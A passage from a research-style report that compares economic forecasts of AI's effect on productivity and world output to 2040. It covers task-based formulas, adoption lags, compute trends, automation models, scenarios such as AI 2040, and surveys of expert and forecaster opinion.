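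The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the bottom row is only a rough guide. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, they make up a smaller share of spending, and the tasks it has not made cheaper start to limit output. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research.

### Why later estimates are higher

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (OECD, 2025) projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and Britain. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives the OECD's range for AI's contribution to TFP growth in the United States as about 0.3 to 0.7 points a year. The bottom of that range is four times Acemoglu's estimate.

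The OECD extends Acemoglu's method, so most of the difference between their estimates comes from the inputs. The OECD assumes AI saves 30% of the cost of a task, about twice Acemoglu's figure once other costs are included. It also expects far wider use. With a 30% saving, its TFP range implies that AI affects roughly 10% to 23% of the economy, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. The OECD also models links between industries. Cheaper legal work, for example, lowers costs for every firm that hires lawyers, which raises the total gain. But the gain shrinks as sectors that AI barely improves become a larger share of the economy.

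Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts 40% of US output as exposed to AI. It borrows the assumption that firms will profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks, so AI affects about 10% of output. It also assumes that savings in labour costs rise from 25% to 40% over several decades, and that adoption follows the path of earlier technologies, with 40% to 50% of workers using AI after ten years. The paper projects that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, because each task that AI makes cheaper raises the level of output only once.

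Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use past technology booms to estimate how much AI will add to annual productivity growth. They get 1.3 percentage points if its effect resembles that of electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 points if it resembles that of the American computer boom. When they use the task formula instead, plausible inputs give anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points, so the formula alone does little to narrow the range.

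Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to growth for ten years is higher because it assumes AI can replace up to a quarter of all work. The ten years begin only once adoption is widespread, and the bank does not say when that will be. The Bank for International Settlements also uses 1.5 points, but it took the number from Goldman Sachs and another study, so it is not independent evidence.

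Two forecasts for the United States fall between Acemoglu's and the OECD's. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* puts the productivity gain at about 3.5% over ten years in its central case. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*.

The next table converts these estimates into GWP in 2040, starting from the OECD's long-run baseline of 1.47 times the 2025 level. The calculation assumes that the whole ten-year gain arrives by 2040 and that the rest of the world gains half as much as the United States.

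| Estimate | Output per worker after ten years | GWP in 2040 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1% higher | 1.48 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% higher | 1.48 |
| Oxford Economics | 3.5% higher | 1.50 |
| OECD | 4–14% higher | 1.50–1.59 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 8–14% higher | 1.54–1.59 |
| Goldman Sachs | 16% higher | 1.61 |

Under all of these estimates, the world economy stays close to the baseline. Assuming half the American gain may be too generous for poorer countries, where fewer people do office work. The IMF, applying Acemoglu's method to Europe, expects gains more than four times as large in Luxembourg as in Romania.

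### Do these projections assume that AI stops improving?

A common criticism is that such estimates assume AI will remain only as capable as it was when researchers first measured it. Acemoglu's inputs are old. The list of exposed tasks dates from 2023, the 27% saving comes from experiments with early chatbots, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology.

AI has improved greatly since then. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. Soto and colleagues note that this length has been doubling every several months for software tasks. Carollo and colleagues add that AI already appears to be speeding up research, for example in mathematics and the study of proteins.

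Coding is a good test of Acemoglu's early estimate that AI cuts labour costs by 27%, because AI has improved especially fast there. If developers write 180% more code, the labour cost of each piece falls by 64%. But finished releases rose by only 30%, which implies a 23% fall in the labour cost of each release, surprisingly close to the early estimate. Releases may still catch up as teams learn to check code faster, and a simple count ignores whether each release contains more than before.

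The estimate for the share of tasks has held up less well. If firms come to use AI profitably for half of the work that the Penn Wharton Budget Model counts as exposed, instead of 23%, AI would affect 20% of the economy. With the OECD's 30% saving, that would double TFP growth. This would require better and cheaper AI than existed in 2023, but nothing close to superintelligence.

The criticism applies less to the other projections. Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that both the saving and the share of affected work will grow, though slowly, and warns that its data cover only AI's initial effects. The OECD's three scenarios assume different speeds of adoption (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). But Penn Wharton, like Acemoglu, leaves out new products, which were a large part of what people gained from electricity and computers.

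Faster research is another omission, but it may matter little at first. In every scenario Korinek and colleagues model, the extra ideas AI produces raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. They consider this a lower bound, since their model omits some ways AI research could speed up automation.

### The case for slow adoption

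AI could keep improving quickly and still raise output slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to grow fast. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them.

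They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. If that gap persists, forecasts that rely on tests with checkable answers will overestimate how much ordinary work AI can take over.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in uses where mistakes can kill people. Software engineering is a harder case for this view because adoption there has been very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, respond that even there AI has not led to mass layoffs. That is evidence against sudden job losses but weaker evidence about output, which could rise a lot while the same people stay employed.

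Electricity is the classic example of slow adoption. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and belts connected every machine to it. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts, and they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the factory around the flow of work. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that this was possible only for manufacturers willing to redesign their factories. Aghion and Bunel put the delay between electricity's arrival and its effect on productivity at about 30 years.

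Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up only in the 1990s, after firms had spent heavily on equipment and software. Some of the gains came from industries that used computers to reorganise their work.

Electricity and computers both eventually raised productivity substantially, so they are better evidence that AI's effect will be delayed than that it will be small. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reason to expect modest growth in 2030 than in 2040.

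### AI as the reason growth stays on trend

Even a large contribution from AI might not lift growth above its past average. US labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, an American technology policy institute. ITIF favours an explanation of the slowdown similar to Jones's, in which growth slows when the gains from one general-purpose technology run out before those from the next arrive.

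On this view, AI could add 0.7 points a year and only return US growth to its post-war average. The estimates in the table above may be too high for the same reason, because they add the gains from AI to the OECD's baseline. That baseline extrapolates from the technical progress of the past 30 years, which include the computer boom. If AI is replacing fading gains from computing, adding it to the baseline counts part of the same progress twice.

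EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* emphasizes that earlier general-purpose technologies made productivity growth accelerate. Such accelerations are compatible with stable long-run growth. US income growth has averaged 2% a year over 150 years, but it has stayed above or below that rate for decades at a time. The 15 years to 2040 could fall entirely within a fast period, so long-run stability is weak evidence against an unusually good 2030s.

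### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

AI has so far spread faster than electricity or computers did, although the argument from slow adoption assumes it will take about as long. Fruits and Stout note that US adults have adopted AI faster than they did personal computers and the internet at comparable stages. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, without the wiring and new machines that factories needed before they could use electricity.

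Fast adoption may not lead to fast productivity growth, because the slow part of electrification was redesigning the factory. The median budget is $35,000, so few firms can have redesigned much around AI yet. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but they note that revolutionary technologies have usually taken a long time to integrate into the economy.

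In Goldman Sachs's reading of history, a productivity boom begins about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. For AI, these two conditions imply different dates. Counting 20 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a boom would begin around 2042, just after the period this report covers. But according to the survey of executives, more than half of firms had already invested in AI by 2025, although most were spending very little.

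If the timing of the boom depends on depth of use, it probably begins between those dates. Office work could change within a few years, because firms can get AI through updates to software they already have. Hospitals and building sites will probably take longer, since they also need new rules or new machines.

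## AI trends continued to 2040, and models of automation without superintelligence

The recent trends in world output and AI companies' sales cannot both continue to 2040. If world output follows its trend, it will be about 50% larger in 2040 than it is today. AI companies' sales would exceed that total well before 2040 if they also stayed on trend. Either trend could break, even if nobody builds superintelligence.

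### Two trends that cannot both last

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Growth from the previous quarter had slowed to 47%. Even at that quarterly rate, Anthropic's yearly revenue would pass gross world product during 2031. If its revenue only doubled every year, it would do so in 2037.

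That can't happen in an economy that grows by 3% a year. Either growth in AI sales slows to about the rate of the rest of the economy, as it eventually did in earlier industries, or AI takes over so much work that economic growth speeds up. Anyone who extends the GDP trend to 2040 assumes the first outcome.

The two trends can coexist for years while the AI industry is small. *Import AI 459*, a newsletter, reports an estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion of US output in 2025, less than 1% of the total, and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year in quality-adjusted terms, which count a more capable model as more output. Spending on AI grew far more slowly because the price of a given capability fell fast. GDP weights each product by what people spend on it, so even enormous growth in a small sector barely changes the total.

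### How fast the inputs are growing

Developers improve AI with more computing power and better algorithms. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year developers need only about a sixth as much computing to reach the same performance.

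| Trend | Recent growth a year | Multiple by 2040 if it continued from 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 370,000 | Electricity, chip factories, capital |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 78 billion | Computing power for experiments |
| Anthropic's revenue | 12-fold | Over a quadrillion | The size of the economy |

None of these rates can last until 2040, but AI could grow a great deal before it reaches its limits. Electricity is one of those limits. If AI data centres use 200 TWh in 2026, the computing power in use grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips do 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, AI's electricity use would grow by almost 80% a year. It would reach 30,000 TWh, about what the whole world uses today, around 2035.

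The International Energy Agency's projections imply much less, about 3,700 TWh for all data centres in 2040. But if AI used 3,000 TWh of that and chips kept improving at the same pace, the computing power in use would still grow by 70% a year, reaching about 1,700 times its 2026 level by 2040.

Chip factories and data centres also take longer to build as they get larger. In a September 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, discussed Edelman's rule of thumb that the first tenfold increase in AI infrastructure takes one year, the next takes two, and so on. Five such increases take 15 years, so by this rule infrastructure in 2040 would be 100,000 times as large as in 2025. If it instead grew fivefold a year, which was then the recent rate for the largest training runs, it would be 30 billion times as large.

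Capital may run short sooner. Edelman guesses that investors will put about ten times a field's current revenue into it. Anthropic's future spending commitments, about $895 billion, are 13 times its annualized revenue in late 2026, though they are spread over several years. If revenue growth slows sharply, investors who follow the tenfold rule will stop paying for larger data centres.

Sevilla and Edelman think algorithmic progress comes mainly from running experiments on many chips. If they are right, and growth in computing power drops to a tenth of its present rate, algorithmic progress will also slow to about a tenth of its present rate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability.

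If finding better algorithms doesn't require more chips, automated researchers could improve AI very quickly, and one of the two speakers would then expect superintelligence almost immediately. A 2040 without superintelligence is therefore more likely if AI research depends on computing power.

### Epoch AI's extrapolation to 2040

Sevilla and Edelman used these trends to describe what they consider the most likely path to 2040, leaving out political reactions. Up to 2030, investment keeps rising, and the largest training run grows to use about a thousand times as much computing as in 2025. AI writes all or nearly all code, AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and US growth rises from about 2% to 4%.

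Two forecasters expect that by about 2035, AI will be able to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the world economy will be growing by 10% a year. One gave 2035 as the date, with a 90% interval that starts in 2027 and ends between 2045 and 2050. The other gave 2034. They do not expect growth to reach 30% at this stage, because people in the US spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks that they could do remotely.

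Growth beyond that depends on robots. If a robot costs $100,000, then $100 billion buys a million of them, far too few to matter to the world economy, and $10 trillion buys 100 million. The speakers imagine AI companies spending the smaller sum as a test, then scaling up over about three years, helped by robots that build robots. By 2038 there could be hundreds of millions of robots. They say "our models break down" around 2040.

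If world growth rises steadily from 3% in 2025 to 4% in 2030 and 10% in 2035, then stays at 10%, GWP in 2040 will be 2.8 times its 2025 level. That is almost twice the OECD's baseline, even without any effect from the robots.

Some of the capability forecasts came true early. One speaker would not have been surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. A proof found with AI settled it fourteen months later, in November 2026. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. Revenue also beat the forecast, which assumed it would double each year.

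The economic forecasts are doing less well. US growth was about 2.4% in 2026, with AI contributing mainly through spending on data centres. The speakers expected high unemployment by 2030 or 2035, but so far the boom has slightly reduced it. Training runs are probably smaller than forecast too. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is no more than the forecast's starting point in 2025. Even so, AI has improved faster than expected, though its effect on output remains small.

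The early successes are better evidence about AI's abilities in mathematics and code than about growth, because a computer can check the answers in those fields but not in most paid work. Sevilla and Edelman also stress that their exact story is very unlikely. One of them thinks the dates by which its events are as likely as not to have happened are perhaps a decade later than in this most likely path, because there are more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. That would put 10% growth around 2045.

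### Why human-level machines could speed up growth

In the OECD's production function, 10% more capital with the same workforce raises output by only about 3%, because each new machine has fewer people to work with. Machines that can replace people remove this limit, because the economy can then reinvest its output in more machine workers as well as more tools. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, describe such capital as able to "self-replicate".

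How fast such an economy grows depends on what the machines cost. Let *s* be the share of output that people invest and *d* the share of machines that wear out each year. Let *c* be the cost of an artificial worker, with its tools and buildings, measured in years of the output it produces. If machines do all the work:

growth rate = *s* / *c* − *d*

The table assumes that 10% of the machines wear out each year and that technology stays the same.

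| Cost of an artificial worker | Growth if people invest 25% of output | Growth if people invest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' output | 2.5% | 15% |
| One year's output | 15% | 40% |
| Six months' output | 40% | 90% |

The top left figure is no higher than growth today, so even full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth if the machines are expensive. Sevilla and Edelman estimate that a humanoid robot less capable than a person cost $100,000 to $1 million in 2025. But people would probably invest more than they do now if machines earned high returns, and prices would fall as factories made more machines. Binder concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The formula above gives that growth rate if, for example, machines cost six months' output and the investment rate is 55%.

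Automated research would add a second source of growth, which Trammell and Korinek describe as capital that can "self-improve". In the semi-endogenous equation, if ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones's figures suggest, technology eventually grows about a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the number of artificial researchers grew by 40% a year, technology growth would rise towards 13% a year. Better technology would make the next machines cheaper, which would raise growth again. This loop, which Davidson thinks used to run through population growth, would continue until something else ran short, such as land, energy or time for experiments.

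Both mechanisms work without superintelligence, as long as machines can match people at nearly all tasks at a lower cost. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the objections to explosive growth and conclude that most are unlikely to be decisive on their own. They call such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Their main uncertainties are how strictly governments would regulate AI, which physical bottlenecks would remain, how much superhuman abilities are worth and how quickly automation could happen.

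Epoch AI's own growth model, GATE, shows how much such results depend on assumptions. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, around a quarter of world output. Actual investment was far lower. Edelman attributes the gap to real investors looking only a year or two ahead, while investors in the model weigh the eventual payoff. GATE also treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for workers at every task. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* therefore advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

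### Economists' scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and let AI automate harder ones over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. In their "business as usual" scenario, there is no limit to how complex human work can be, so enough harder tasks always remain for people to do, and wages keep rising, as they have since the Industrial Revolution.

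In their other main scenarios, human work does have a maximum complexity, and AI reaches it within either 20 years or five. Wages then collapse because machines can do anything a person can. Cunningham reports that full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but would still double the economy about every four years. Counting from 2024, full automation would arrive around 2044, so the most dramatic effects would come just after 2040.

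Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario is much less restrictive than an official forecaster's. It allows AI to keep improving forever and requires only that people always have something valuable left to do. A world without superintelligence could meet that condition, but it would not if AI matched people at everything, because machines could then do any task that people can.

Korinek also led the work on the scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, which cover the United States up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios stop in 2030 mainly because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

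The table extends their results to 2040 under two assumptions: AI's effect on the level of GDP stays the same after 2030, and US output otherwise follows the Congressional Budget Office's projection, reaching 1.32 times its 2025 level by 2040.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | US GDP in 2040 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 1.34 |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 1.43 |
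| Extreme | 32% higher | 1.74 |

If AI's effect stops growing in 2030, even the extreme case averages only 3.8% growth a year over the 15 years. A short burst of automation can therefore be dramatic at the time but have a fairly moderate effect on total growth by 2040. But there is no obvious reason for AI's effect to stop growing in 2030. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median answers implied growth close to the substantial scenario. Planners can use this as a measure of what the public expects, but it's weak evidence about what AI will do.

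RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares two worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI consists of specialised systems that make people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems act on their own, copy themselves and take over research and other work. Across many simulations, Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. The mean is higher because output grows by several orders of magnitude in a few simulations.

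If Tool World grew at the OECD's baseline rate and Agent World's growth advantage were the same every year, GWP in 2040 would be 1.47 times its 2025 level in Tool World. In Agent World, it would be 2.1 times its 2025 level with the median advantage and 2.5 times with the average one. The Agent World figures are probably too high, because the advantage widens towards the end. Where AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's annual growth is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. Partly automated research brings much smaller gains.

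In the simulations, the best predictors of the gap are how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing power. RAND assumes the agents are safe and do what people want, so its figures leave out losses from accidents or misuse.

### *AI 2040*: superintelligence delayed, growth explosive

The clearest example of explosive growth without superintelligence is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. In this plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, preventing the superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Governments hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 and allow a careful move towards superintelligence only in 2040.

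In the AI 2040 scenario, US output grows by about 50% in 2032, and the share of all work done by AI and robots, measured by value, rises from 20% in 2032 to 85% in 2035, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that growth then stays a little above 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the OECD's baseline, it grows by about a quarter over the same decade.

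In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, explains the speed of growth by treating AI workers as a population. Their number grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which could mean doubling once or twice a year. At first they are too few to affect the economy much. Once they outnumber people, the whole economy grows at close to their rate.

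The change could be sudden. Suppose machines initially supply 1% as much labour as people, and that machine labour doubles every year while human labour stays constant.

| Year | Machine labour (human labour = 100) | Growth in total labour that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 14% |
| 7 | 128 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 84% |

In the first year, machines add less to total labour than population growth did in the 1990s. Weak effects on GDP in 2026 are therefore as consistent with this path as with one where machine labour never grows beyond a few percent.

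In the scenario, governments fear that faster growth would destabilise them, so they limit the economy to about one doubling a year by selling permits for robots and computing power. The review finds growth of 80% a year too high and guesses 30% to 60%, partly because a cap on robots would slow the economy more than the scenario assumes. Even 30% a year from 2033 to 2039 would multiply output by more than six. The review also expects long disputes over how to share the permits between countries. China would object to limits based on population, and the United States to limits based on how many robots each country already has.

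A more basic objection is that AI's economic effects have so far lagged far behind its test results, and the same could happen with expert-level AI. Kokotajlo replies that most people imagine the 2030s with today's AI in wider use, whereas the scenario has AI that equals a top expert in practically every profession and costs less. Even if all progress stopped now, Kokotajlo would expect today's AI to bring a change comparable to the internet over the next 20 years. By the estimates based on the American computer boom, a change of that size would put GWP in 2040 at about 1.54 times its 2025 level, well within the ordinary range.

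The growth figures are predictions of what would happen under the deal, which the AI Futures Project recommends but does not expect. Hamamoto reports that the project's authors put the odds of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. The figures come from the project's own economic model, and the authors call the exact numbers uncertain but stand by the general picture of a transformed economy. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* concedes that the plan hardly matters if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

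The 200-fold figure also depends on how statisticians add up goods whose prices move in opposite directions. In the scenario, automation makes thinking and manufactured goods very cheap, while land becomes more expensive. As people spend a growing share of their income on things machines can't make more of, those things get more weight in real GDP and slow its growth. The best-known objection to explosive growth starts from the same observation.

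### Weak links

Charles Jones has argued that weak links, the tasks that are hard to automate, can hold back a growth explosion. For example, a house needs plans, permits, bricks and builders. Even if AI makes the plans free and instant, the builders' speed still limits how many houses get finished.

Economists measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. Suppose an economy has two kinds of task that are equally important, and let *a* and *b* be how much of each it gets done, compared with today. With an elasticity of 0.5:

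output = 1 / (½ / *a* + ½ / *b*)

Today *a* and *b* both equal 1, so output is 1. If AI makes the first half of the tasks ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8. If it makes them infinitely productive, ½ / *a* becomes zero and output only doubles, to 2.

A doubling over 15 years still adds 4.7% a year to growth. Added to the OECD's baseline, that would raise GWP to 2.9 times its 2025 level by 2040. The doubling assumes that everyone who did the automated tasks stops working. If they all moved to the other half of the tasks, *b* would rise to 2 and output would be 4. The next table shows the same calculation for other shares of work, with the gains spread over 15 years.

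| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Extra growth a year | Output if they all move to other tasks | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.7% | 1.2 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2 | 4.7% | 4 | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 17% | 100 | 36% |

The 30% row matches Epoch AI's estimate of the share of work that people could do remotely. If AI took over all of that work within ten years instead of 15, and workers moved freely, the extra growth would be 7.4% a year. Adding normal US growth of 2% gives over 9%, close to Sevilla and Edelman's figure of 10% for an economy with automated thinking but few robots. Their forecast can therefore hold even with weak links, but only if displaced office workers find other work quickly.

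In practice, many would not. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% below their path without AI and wages in other jobs 34% above it, because workers like electricians become scarce. A software engineer who wants to be an electrician needs years of training. Actual output would probably lie between the two output columns, nearer the lower one if automation happened fast.

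Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and that Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a value even lower than 0.5. At 0.25, unlimited productivity in half of all tasks raises output by only 26% if displaced workers stay idle, but multiplies it by 2.5 if they move to the remaining tasks. Even if tasks could not replace each other at all, moving all the displaced workers would double output, because twice as many people would be doing the remaining work. If the elasticity is above one, unlimited productivity in a few tasks gives unlimited output.

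Past experience is evidence for a low value. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected rapid progress in computer chips to make the economy accelerate, but US growth stayed on its old trend, as FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) points out. On a smaller scale, the software developers who wrote 180% more code with AI made only 30% more releases. However, computers have only ever done a limited range of tasks. Their record shows that making a few tasks almost free has little effect, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do most tasks.

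Weak links also limit growth less if automation is fast. If AI automated half of all tasks in five years and workers moved freely, growth would average over 30% a year during that period and then level off. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly concludes that rapid partial automation can cause a short surge of explosive growth despite bottlenecks. Modellers can always remove the surge by adding more bottlenecks, but Epoch AI warns that doing so risks forcing the model to give the answer they wanted.

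### What would keep growth near its trend

If "near trend" means that world growth averages no more than 4% a year to 2040, GWP can reach at most 1.8 times its 2025 level, which is about 22% above the OECD's baseline. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI would add that 22% by making about 10% of tasks almost free if displaced workers found other work, or 18% if they didn't. The limit applies to the world as a whole, so rich countries could automate more if poorer ones automated less.

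Growth could stay below that limit if AI stopped improving soon, since its present abilities would probably bring gains like those from computers or the internet. Improvement might stop if investors lost patience before revenue caught up with spending, or if algorithmic progress stalled without larger experiments. Even with much better AI, growth could stay ordinary if the tasks AI can't do limited how much the others could add to output, and people moved into those tasks slowly. Expensive robots would also help keep growth ordinary, because most work still includes some physical tasks.

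Law could have the same effect, but only if it limited the use of AI as well as the training of stronger systems. In *AI 2040*, governments strictly control training, but output still almost doubles every year because they let companies run billions of copies of existing AI. Rules requiring a human to do or approve work in fields such as medicine, law or construction would do more to keep growth normal than a ban on superintelligence.

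Growth to 2040 could also stay near its trend because automation started late. If machine labour reached 1% of human labour in 2037 and doubled every year, total labour would be only 7% higher by 2040, and GWP that year would look ordinary. By 2043, total labour would be growing by about 24% a year.

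## What experts and financial markets expect, and how sure they are

Models of automation project anything from an ordinary economy in 2040 to one many times today's size, depending on the modeller's assumptions. Surveys show which of those assumptions experts find plausible. Most economists expect growth to stay fairly close to its trend even if AI advances quickly, while people who forecast AI disagree by about twenty years over when it will match human professionals. Bond prices fit the economists' view better, but they are weak evidence.

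### World growth per person

In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published a median forecast that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They surveyed 16 economists and also used a statistical method, according to Yale University's account of the study, which ScienceBlog reprinted as *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*. Both methods suggested that growth was much less certain than most climate-economy models assumed.

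*Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) reports interim results from the first 11 economists to reply. Each saw charts of growth since 1900, then gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average yearly growth. Their central estimates ran from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. Based on curves Christensen fitted to the answers, one economist was 80% sure that growth over 90 years would average between 2.1% and 2.6%, while another's 80% range was almost 13 times as wide.

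The statistical half of the study uses the method from *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016). Like the 113-country model, this method lets average growth drift over time.

Rennert (2021) reports a later, more pessimistic survey, in which the median expert expected much lower long-run growth than the statistical model of Müller, Stock and Watson projected. Growth above 4% a year or close to zero was possible but very unlikely, according to both the experts and the model. Rennert's projections run to 2300, so the gap between the experts and the model may not apply to the next 15 years.

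Both groups of economists answered before ChatGPT existed. World output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 2010, which is somewhat below the 2018 median forecast but well within the forecast range.

### From 90 years to 15

If average growth up to 2040 were as uncertain as the 90-year average, the 80% interval for growth per person would run from 0.7% to 3.5% a year. With population growth of 0.7% a year, the interval for GWP in 2040 would be 1.23 to 1.86 times its 2025 level, with a median of 1.52. This range is only illustrative, because a 15-year average can be more or less certain than a 90-year one.

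A 15-year forecast could be less certain than a 90-year one because good and bad years have less time to cancel out. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, these shocks add 0.16 points to the spread of a 90-year average (1.5 / √90) but 0.39 points to that of a 15-year average (1.5 / √15). But the trend also has less time to change. An economist in 2015 might have worried that growth would fade away by 2080, or hoped for a new industrial revolution in 2060, but neither would affect output in 2040.

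In the last row of the table, the trend starts at a known 2.1% and then follows a random walk, so the trend's contribution to the spread shrinks with the square root of the horizon.

| Assumption about the next 15 years | Standard deviation of average growth | 80% interval, % a year per person | GWP in 2040 (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread as over 90 years | 1.1 | 0.7–3.5 | 1.23–1.86 |
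| Trend unknown but constant, plus yearly shocks | 1.2 | 0.6–3.6 | 1.22–1.88 |
| Trend known today but drifting, plus yearly shocks | 0.6 | 1.3–2.9 | 1.36–1.69 |

The last row is probably closest to the truth, since economists know roughly how fast the world is growing now. It also nearly matches the simple random-walk model's range of 1.32 to 1.68. For *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, Christensen planned to ask about 2010–2025 and 2025–2050 separately, which would have been more useful here, but the published study covers only 2010–2050 and 2010–2100.

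### What economists expect AI to do

Neither of these surveys was about AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public on that subject between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were split almost equally between companies and policy institutes. All the questions concerned the United States.

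Karger and colleagues paid the respondents, who spent an average of eight hours each on the survey. But the researchers had invited 4,866 experts, so those who answered may be unusual. Only two of the 69 economists came from the sample of Nobel laureates and other famous names. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited, which changed the results little.

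Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could match people on both cost and reliability. It did not have to be in use.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
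| Moderate | Help run partly autonomous laboratories; do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days; work in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

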